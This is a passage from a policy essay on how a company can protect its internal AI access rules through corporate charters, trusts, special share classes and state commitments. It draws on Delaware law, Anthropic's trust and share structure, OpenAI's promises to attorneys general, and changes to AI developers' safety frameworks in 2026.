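A company's access policy ranks below most of its other rules. The board can override the policy, the company's founding documents limit the board, and state law limits those documents. Each level has its own amendment rule, so an executive who can't change the access policy directly may be able to change a rule above it. People who want to protect the policy can also use the higher levels, where rules are usually harder to change. AI developers have already put some unusual protections there, including a trust that elects directors and a set of promises to state attorneys general.

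### The ranks of rules in a Delaware company

OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. If the example company were one too, it would have five ranks of rules.

| Rank | What it might contain | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| State corporation law | The default voting rules for every rank below | Two-thirds of all members of each house of Delaware's legislature, subject to the governor's veto |
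| Certificate of incorporation, or charter | The classes of shares and their votes | The board proposes a change, and holders of a majority of the voting power approve it |
| Bylaws | How directors meet and vote | The stockholders, and also the board if the certificate allows it |
| Board resolution | The creation of the access committee | A majority of the directors at a valid meeting |
| Internal policy | Who may use an unfiltered model | Whoever the board has put in charge of it |

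If two rules conflict, the higher-ranking one applies. The committee's four-vote rule is in the lowest rank, so it binds the committee but not the board. If the example company has seven directors, four make a quorum by default and a majority of those present decides, so three directors could abolish the access committee at a meeting that only four or five attend.

The company's bylaws could require the votes of five directors for any change to the committee. But stockholders can normally repeal a bylaw by simple majority, and most certificates also let the board amend the bylaws. The same three directors could then make the two-step change at one meeting, first deleting the requirement and then abolishing the committee.

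The certificate is a safer place, because neither the board nor the stockholders can amend it alone. An amendment that would harm the special rights of one class of shares must also be approved by the holders of that class in a separate vote. A class can consist of a single share, whose owner can then veto changes to that share's rights.

### Section 242(b)(4) and its limits

Under section 242(b)(4) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, if a company's certificate requires a larger vote of directors or stockholders than the law does, changing that requirement takes the same larger vote. Suppose the example company's certificate requires 80 percent of stockholders' votes to abolish the access committee. Holders of 60 percent can't first lower the requirement to 60 percent and then abolish the committee. Delaware companies therefore get double entrenchment for these clauses, the protection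 the Australian colonies overlooked, even if the drafters forgot to write it.

The section protects only some provisions of a certificate and doesn't protect bylaws. If the certificate said that no one may use an unfiltered model alone, but set no special threshold for changing that rule, the board and an ordinary majority of stockholders could delete it. Judges also read supermajority clauses narrowly because these clauses let a minority defeat a majority. In *Centaur Partners v. National Intergroup* (1990), Delaware's Supreme Court required such clauses to be clear and unambiguous.

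A merger can also get around a protected clause, much as "Access Policy 2.0" could get around the committee's rules. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court let a merger replace one class of preferred shares without the separate class vote that a harmful charter amendment would have needed. The preferred stockholders in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998) got a class vote because their certificate covered changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Similar wording could help protect an access committee.

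The legislature can change these rules. In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. At first, such a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to give up that purpose. In 2020 the legislature lowered the threshold to a simple majority, unless a company's certificate requires more. Companies that had relied on state law for the supermajority lost it without their stockholders voting on the change.

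Delaware also has a financial reason to keep companies happy, since much of its revenue comes from incorporating them. In March 2025, after several well-known companies had left or threatened to leave, the state made it harder to sue controlling stockholders. A company that dislikes Delaware's rules can move to another state, as Tesla did in 2024. These risks are remote for an access policy, but they show that entrenching a rule in the certificate protects it only against people inside the company, and only while the company stays under the same law.

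### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stockholders normally have the sole power to elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors to favor investors over people who have no contract with the company, such as people a dangerous model might harm. Its status as a public benefit corporation already allowed its directors to consider such people but gave them little incentive to do so. Anthropic therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust received a special class of stock called Class T, which let it elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years.

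Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. They can ask the company for information, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. A reviewer of access logs would need a firmer right to information, because many logs contain customers' data.

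The lawyers also set out three ways to change the trust or its powers.

| Who must agree | When this route is open |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | At any time |
| The trustees and the directors | Only until the trustees can elect a majority of the directors |
| A supermajority of the stockholders, without the trustees | At any time, but the required share rises as the trust gains power |

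It makes sense to prevent the trustees and directors from enlarging the trust's powers without anyone else's consent. Once the trustees can choose most of the board, requiring the board's agreement does little to limit them.

The stockholders' route is more controversial. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and defended it by saying that the trust was an experiment, and that people seldom get experiments right the first time. The threshold would rise over time because the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. This is a reasonable way to handle a new institution because it avoids permanently entrenching a mistake and gives notice that change will become harder.

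But neither account gave the percentages, and critics objected that the trust might be powerless. If stockholders can abolish a trust that blocks something they want, the trustees may avoid blocking anything important, so the stockholders would never need to use their power. The headline of Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, is a blunt statement of this objection. The worry would be less serious if the supermajority had to include many investors with different interests.

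The strength of a supermajority rule depends on which shares count as well as on the percentage required. Anthropic's general counsel said in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares and would not count in the supermajority. That prevents the two companies from voting to abolish the trust, but it also leaves fewer shareholders for anyone seeking to abolish it to persuade. If a quarter of all shares can't vote, 75 percent of the voting shares is only about 56 percent of all shares.

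In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a commentator who writes as loops (2026) examined the certificate of incorporation in force before the company's planned sale of shares to the public. It contained no provision for other stockholders to override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several other classes and the trust's own consent. The commentator inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

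This is possible because the certificate sets out what the Class T share can do, while the trust agreement determines who decides how to use it. Stockholders who can rewrite the trust agreement could leave the share's right to elect directors as it was and change the people who exercise it, much as South Africa's government kept the two-thirds rule and changed the Senate.

A vacant board seat can also weaken the trust without any amendment. In the spring of 2026, the trust's appointees held four of the board's seven seats. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not filled his seat by early October. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and according to loops, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote to let him use models without supervision would presumably count as a conflict, but a vote to loosen the rules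 for the research team might not.

### One share for the trust and one for the founders

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes and separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
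|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | The remaining 49.9 percent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
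| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust would elect four directors, and the holders of the F and A shares would elect three, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) notes that one of the trust's seats carries additional approval requirements. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

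The Anthropic founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they could give away 98 percent and keep the controlling vote. They would then own about 0.2 percent of the company, and no new issue of stock could dilute their 50.1 percent of the vote.

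A majority of the founders decides how to vote the F share, which currently takes four of them. If they can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, which leaves the decision to public shareholders. The share disappears if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. With three left, two could direct a majority of the votes. Ya Libnan reported that successors count towards the minimum, so the share could also outlast the founders.

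The rule on class votes protects both special shares, since an amendment that harms the rights of either one generally needs its holder's consent. Anthropic designed the trust to check the people who run the company, whereas the F share keeps its company's leaders in place. The F share resembles a constitutional clause that guarantees the current cabinet half the votes in every referendum.

One argument for giving founders control of stockholder votes is that they can refuse investors who might press for wider access to riskier models in order to grow faster. Founders who have given away most of their shares would also gain less from a risky release. But an access policy also has to restrain insiders, including the founders, who have a great deal of power. Anthropic itself has recommended controls that even a chief executive can't get around, and a share that strengthens the chief executive's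 position in stockholder votes doesn't provide them.

Once the F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies used to adopt staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. With seven directors, a newcomer who wins every seat up for election in one year gets three at most and has to win again the next year to gain a majority. This applies the idea of a second vote after an election to the board instead of to a rule.

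### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from his reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's main check on the founders depends on people who work for them.

The founders and employees probably couldn't do this by amending the certificate, even if the employees voted in favor. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. The trust could also refuse its consent to any change that harmed the rights of the Class T share.

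An override through the trust agreement is much more plausible, because the 2023 failsafe worked that way. The founders' 50.1 percent is a bare majority, so they would need other votes under any rule that required more. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic limits employees' votes to "certain limited matters". Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Both descriptions would fit a role for employees in approving changes to the trust, though neither proves it. Mowshowitz's reading is consistent with the trust's original design and more credible than a claim that the founders alone could overrule the trustees.

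It is unclear how much requiring the employees' consent would protect the trust. They might object to a dangerous change, but they depend on the founders for their jobs, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. A vote by thousands of employees would be hard to keep quiet, though, so the trustees, journalists and regulators would probably hear of the plan before it succeeded. Requiring such a vote before the two groups could overrule the trust would therefore have some value, even if the founders were likely to win.

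The founders' share also makes any ordinary stockholder supermajority easier for them to reach. If a change to the trust needed 75 percent of all general votes, the F share would provide 50.1 points, and the founders would need only half of the public's 49.9 points, minus any votes from their own Class A shares. If the threshold excluded the F share, they would need three-quarters of the other votes. A drafter who gives one group a block of votes should therefore exclude that block from votes on changing the body that checks the group.

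An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so its agreement has to name who can enforce it. Sharma reports that investors can do so if they hold at least 10 percent of the voting power, not counting the F share and any shares the trustees own. They must have held that stake for a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement separately.

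That is a very demanding test for outsiders. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL mentions, a tenth of all Anthropic's shares would cost $150 billion, and a tenth of the voting shares somewhat less. By comparison, Delaware law lets stockholders with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit. Members of the public harmed by a misused model can't bring either kind of case.

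### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has a protection that Anthropic's trust lacks, because OpenAI made promises to state officials outside the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it converted its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have asked a court to stop the conversion. They let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions, which Delaware recorded in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

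Some of these conditions come close to an access policy. When directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. At first, nearly everyone on one board also sat on the other, but the terms required that within a year the foundation have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the chair.

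OpenAI's board can't repeal these terms by its own vote. It agreed to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, and it can't rewrite its agreement with California without the state's consent. This resembles ratification by a separate body, with the advantage that the company neither pays nor chooses the ratifiers.

The protection has limits. Advance notice gives an attorney general time to object but no veto, and an attorney general who receives a notice may decide to do nothing. Both attorneys general are elected, and both offices were on the ballot in November 2026, so OpenAI may ask for changes from people who had no part in the original agreement. They also have thousands of other charities to supervise and can't watch daily events inside a laboratory. The committee's strongest power is to halt releases, which wouldn't stop a chief executive from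 using an unreleased model alone over a weekend.

The arrangement also arose from unusual circumstances. OpenAI needed the two officials' cooperation to complete a very valuable deal, and the officials used that need to obtain promises. A company that has always been for-profit may never need comparable cooperation from them. It could still voluntarily sign a contract with a public body, but would probably offer weaker terms.

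### Facebook's vote on ending the vote

In 2009, after an outcry over new terms of service, Facebook promised its users a vote on any proposed policy change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding only if more than 30 percent of active users took part, and was otherwise advisory.

In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the votes, arguing that the system encouraged quantity of comments over quality. Enough users commented to force a vote. About 669,000 people took part, and 88 percent of them wanted to keep the existing rules. But to be binding, the result needed votes from roughly 30 percent of Facebook's users, or about 300 million people. Turnout was 0.07 percent, and the company abolished the votes.

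Facebook followed its own amendment rule, which also applied to changes to the rule itself, unlike the New South Wales rule of 1855. The flaw was that the company got its way by default when too few people voted, so not voting in effect supported the company. If Facebook had needed 30 percent of users to approve a change, the same turnout would have preserved the users' rights. But that requirement would also have frozen the policy, since hardly any proposal could have reached 30 percent.

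A turnout requirement for an access policy would present the same choice. Most employees and customers will ignore a vote about log retention, even an important one. The example company shouldn't make a large electorate its main safeguard, and if it does consult one, low turnout should leave the existing supervision in place. Facebook's users also had no higher-ranking rule to protect their vote. Management had adopted the vote as a policy, and the company's stockholders and directors had never bound themselves to keep it.

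### How these devices reach an access policy

Most protections in certificates and trusts decide who sits on the board. They affect an access policy mainly through the directors, who can adopt a resolution, supervise the chief executive or appoint a new one. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect, because the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

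Suppose the example company had the same kind of trust, with the power to elect four of seven directors. On Friday afternoon the access committee votes three to two to let the chief executive use an unfiltered model alone. The outside trustee on the committee tells the other trustees at once. The trustees can't cancel the exception themselves, so they must persuade the directors they elected to cancel it, or replace them. Those directors must then call a meeting, which may require several days' notice, and pass a resolution. The chief executive can use the model all weekend before that happens.

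The trustees can do much more before a dispute begins, when they can choose directors who understand access controls. Those directors can pass a resolution that requires the committee to follow its four-vote rule and get the trustees' approval for amendments. An administrator could then refuse to load the Friday amendment because the trustees had not approved it. But the resolution would last only as long as a majority of the board supported it, so the trust would have to keep its board seats filled.

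Anthropic's trustees also have some more direct role in access. loops found that the company must notify them before it takes certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. This gives the directors chosen by the trust a chance to intervene before a copy leaves the company. Anthropic's safety policy also requires the trust's approval for certain risk reports, but that policy ranks below the certificate that lets the trust choose directors.

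A special share can carry rights over particular decisions as well as board seats. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain actions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. That September, the government reportedly used this power to keep an Illinois plant running. The example company's certificate could likewise require the trust's consent to end the logging of unfiltered models or abolish the outside reviewer. Delaware's rule on class votes would then make it hard to remove that right without the trust's agreement, provided the clause also covered mergers.

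The list would have to be short. Certificates are public, so they are a poor place for security details. The board and the stockholders would both have to approve any correction to a badly worded clause. Trustees with other jobs couldn't review every new partner or temporary permission, so their veto should cover only rules in the top tier.

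## How AI developers change their safety and access rules today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These frameworks are the closest public equivalents to an access policy. They set out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, how it secures its models and when it would hold a model back. Legally, they are ordinary internal policies, which rank below a company's certificate of incorporation and bylaws.

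The table compares the amendment rules in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Not stated |
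| Who approves it | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Notice and reasons | New text public by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences | Not stated | Not stated |
| Delay before it takes effect | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who can review it | Not stated for changes; an outside firm checks about once a year that the company followed its main procedures | The board, which can reverse management's decisions | Not stated |
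| Does the amendment rule protect itself? | No | No | There is no detailed rule to protect |

The companies publish more than these rules require. For example, OpenAI explained its 2025 revision in a public post. But a company can more easily stop disclosing what it shares voluntarily than what the rules require.

Anthropic's rule is the most detailed of the three. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, both interprets it and is one of two people who propose changes to it. Read literally, the rule also lets the chief executive keep a stricter proposal from reaching the board, although directors could still act under their general powers.

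The trust's role has a gap like the one in Queensland's constitution in 1908. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers and for any risk report that justifies going ahead largely because competitors' models are just as dangerous. But the board only has to consult the trust before it changes the policy. If the trustees were about to reject a risk report, the chief executive and the officer could propose deleting the approval requirement, and the board could agree. The trust's power to elect most of the directors, which comes from the certificate rather than the policy, makes this unlikely.

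### Small revisions and built-in exceptions

Anthropic's four revisions after February 2026 came 37, 27, 27 and 43 days apart. Some strengthened oversight. The April 29 version, for instance, gave the trust a say over external reviewers and let it request a review. Others narrowed a trigger or reduced what people outside a small group could see.

In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. Its reason was that a growing company needs to confine very sensitive information. That is a fair point, but the change also means fewer people can notice when a report leaves something out.

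The July version also revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic had already reworded in April. Under the new wording, AI tools can make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, if other obstacles grow and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic's reason was that there would be less reason to expect a runaway acceleration in that case. The definition matters because crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted risk report. The new definition may well be better, but Anthropic adopted it by the same procedure it uses to correct typing errors, since its policy has only one tier for changes.

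Companies sometimes amend a rule because they have already broken it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in the new version of its policy, saying that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. The delay did no apparent harm, and the company deserves credit for reporting it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule was badly designed or merely inconvenient, which is one reason for someone not bound by the rule to approve changes to it.

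A framework can also include exceptions that let a developer relax its rules without amending them. In the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already done so, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgment and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's. An exception with conditions is better than an improvised one, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the conditions are met.

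### What the frameworks cover inside the company

All three frameworks cover some dangers from inside the company, mainly models that act against their developers' wishes and theft of the weights. They contain much less about employees who misuse models they are allowed to use.

Anthropic goes furthest, with plans for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development work and use AI systems to search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behavior by staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers reviewing models before employees use them, monitoring internal use and securing the weights. However, the standard that would restrain even the chief executive appears only in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. None of its commitments specifies which employees may use an unfiltered model or requires a second person to be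 present.

The mitigations described in Anthropic's risk reports are partly binding. The company promises either to follow the practices a report describes or to record noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. These reports appear every three to six months, so Anthropic could loosen a staff restriction in January and tell the public in June.

OpenAI's framework covers significant AI agents that only its own staff use. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, meaning it could create new routes to severe harm. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also sets security levels for model weights. Neither framework lists who may use which internal model or includes a procedure for changing such a list.

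Both companies surely have internal access rules, since someone has to set the permissions in the software. But outsiders can't tell who can change unpublished rules, and may not learn that they have changed. Even a document meant for publication can reach employees first. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting breaches of its framework, which it posted publicly on March 24.

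### The February 2026 revision

In the version of its safety framework in force from May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic replaced that framework on February 24, 2026.

The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans regardless of what others do, but does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In that case, the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

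Anthropic followed its ordinary amendment procedure, which already required a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, approval by the board and consultation with the trust. It published the new text and its reasons on the day the change took effect. Although the change affected the most important promise in the document, no rule required a larger majority of directors, the trust's consent, a waiting period or a second vote.

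Anthropic gave a serious reason for the change. The risk to the world depends on every developer, so if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The company that stopped can also no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and an insider who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

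Homer's Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because the crew had orders to tighten the ropes if he asked to be freed. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, had promised to hold back under pressure but kept the power to release themselves from that promise.

Some critics of the revision did not want the old promise back. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research center GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow. It called the new risk reports valuable but noted that they rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting, and it warned that other developers could use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that without a fixed threshold the danger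 could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

GovAI is right about honesty, but its argument justifies changing an unrealistic promise openly, not putting the change into effect on the day outsiders first read it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen", so there was apparently time for 60 days of public comment.

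A footnote in the old framework allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. The revision replaced a general promise, which had this narrow exception, with a promise that applies only in certain competitive conditions. If Anthropic had needed the trust's consent for the change, the trust might have asked why the footnote wasn't enough.

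The promise was not entrenched, and Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months, when it came to think that keeping it might have serious drawbacks. The withdrawal doesn't prove bad faith, because Anthropic could have learned things in that time that justified it. But anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it, was depending on the leadership continuing to agree with it. Stronger entrenchment might not have changed the outcome, since the directors and trustees may all have found the argument about competitors convincing. It would, however, have required Anthropic to convince people before the change, when an objection could still have altered the text.

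### Claude and the Department of Defense

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different rule under much greater pressure. The US Department of Defense had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, the day Anthropic's revised framework took effect, he gave chief executive Dario Amodei until that Friday to accept that wording.

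The department said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can infer from data that is legal to buy. Amodei refused on February 26.

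The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. After its users and employees objected, OpenAI amended the agreement within days to spell out limits on domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued in March, and on March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

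The rule at stake came from Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude. The amendment rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy does not apply to the usage policy. Anthropic has also allowed itself to adjust its restrictions for government customers by contract if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. If Amodei had wanted to accept Hegseth's terms, no published rule would have required him to ask the board, consult the trust or record the change in a log.

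Anthropic had not entrenched its pause commitment or its two restrictions on military use. Within three days, it dropped the commitment and kept the restrictions, most likely because its leaders still believed in the restrictions but no longer believed in the commitment. Its refusal to drop the restrictions shows that an unentrenched rule can survive threats from a very powerful outsider if the people in charge support it, but not that the rule would survive if they wanted to remove it.

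Entrenchment might have helped Anthropic in the negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator with limited authority can be harder to pressure, because the other side gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot agree. If changing the two restrictions had required the trust's consent and 30 days' notice, Amodei could truthfully have answered that nobody at the company could accept by Friday. The government might still have punished the company, or turned to a supplier with more flexible rules, as it did.

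### The 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which in turn help to build the next ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as one of several voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time".

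In the same essay, Amodei recommended that the law require a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors, and reported that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. In a scathing response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, in which case six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days.

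Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, thought the measure was modest but worthwhile. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of keeping each waiting period throughout the coming acceleration. The group considers these median estimates very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
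|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates depend on the company keeping the rule for as long as it matters, and the rule has almost no protection. Amodei announced it in an essay on his personal website and described it as an experiment. It is not part of version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so that policy's amendment procedure does not apply. As far as anyone outside can tell, Amodei could end the rule himself, as could the executives who run research, with his approval. The board could order him to keep it, but nothing public requires him to ask the directors before ending it, consult the trust or announce that it has ended.

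The rule is most likely to come under pressure when it would do the most good. If a competitor released a much stronger model on the third day of a wait, Anthropic's researchers would have a new model that might help them catch up, but they could not use it for that for another 11 days. The reasoning behind the February revision, that restraint by one company achieves little while others race ahead, would apply equally here.

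The wording also leaves room for disagreement about whether a model "advances the frontier" and when its training has ended, since developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run. Safety research is exempt, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. A researcher who wanted to start early could relabel the project without asking anyone to change the rule.

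Anthropic could give the experiment some protection with little effort. If it described the wait in its next risk report, its existing policy would require it to report a noteworthy departure. Putting the wait in the Responsible Scaling Policy would add the board's approval and a public log. The company could still end a failed experiment after taking either step.

Amodei's proposed legislation has a better amendment rule than the one Anthropic has for itself. As quoted by Häggström, the proposal would let a qualified agency increase the waiting period substantially. Amodei does not mention a power to shorten it. An outside body could therefore tighten the rule quickly, but loosening it below the original period would presumably take a new law.

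### What the law requires when a framework changes

Lawmakers have begun to regulate changes to these frameworks, mainly by requiring companies to disclose them. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law or code | Status | Duty when the framework changes | Power to stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change | None |
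| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties in the EU's AI Act | Record how and why the framework changed; give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days | None over the text |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change | None |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models and the security of unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Before the law, a developer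 that ignored its published framework mainly risked damage to its reputation.

But the law requires a company to follow only the framework in force at the time. Suppose the example company is large enough to fall under SB 53 and its framework includes the rule against using unfiltered models alone. On a Friday the committee adopts an exception for the chief executive, who uses a model alone the next day. The company still has about four weeks to publish the change and a justification. It would have followed its framework throughout, and the public would learn of the exception only after the chief executive had used it. Anthropic's practice of publishing by the effective date is stricter, though only by up to 30 days. Two of its versions in 2026 were replaced 27 days after they took effect, so under the legal deadline alone, a version could be replaced before the company had to explain it.

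The duty to justify a change applies to whichever document a company uses to comply. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses some legal requirements in separate compliance documents. If a company puts its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document, it can probably weaken them without having to justify the change. A legislature could close this gap by applying the duty to every published safety commitment, but companies might respond by publishing fewer of them.

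Companies that sign the EU code must assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it. They send updates to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their models, but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks. The code seems to have influenced how companies write their rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on change management, with one part on updates and approval and another on "framework assessment", a term used in the code.

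The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or withdraw it from the market. This comes closest to a power to stop a dangerous change, but the Commission acts on models and risks and doesn't approve changes to a company's rules. Its powers are also clearest for models on the European market, so a decision about which employees may use an unreleased model in California could fall largely outside them.

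New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version dropped the prohibition but kept the duties to publish and report, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

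### Knowing about a change and stopping it

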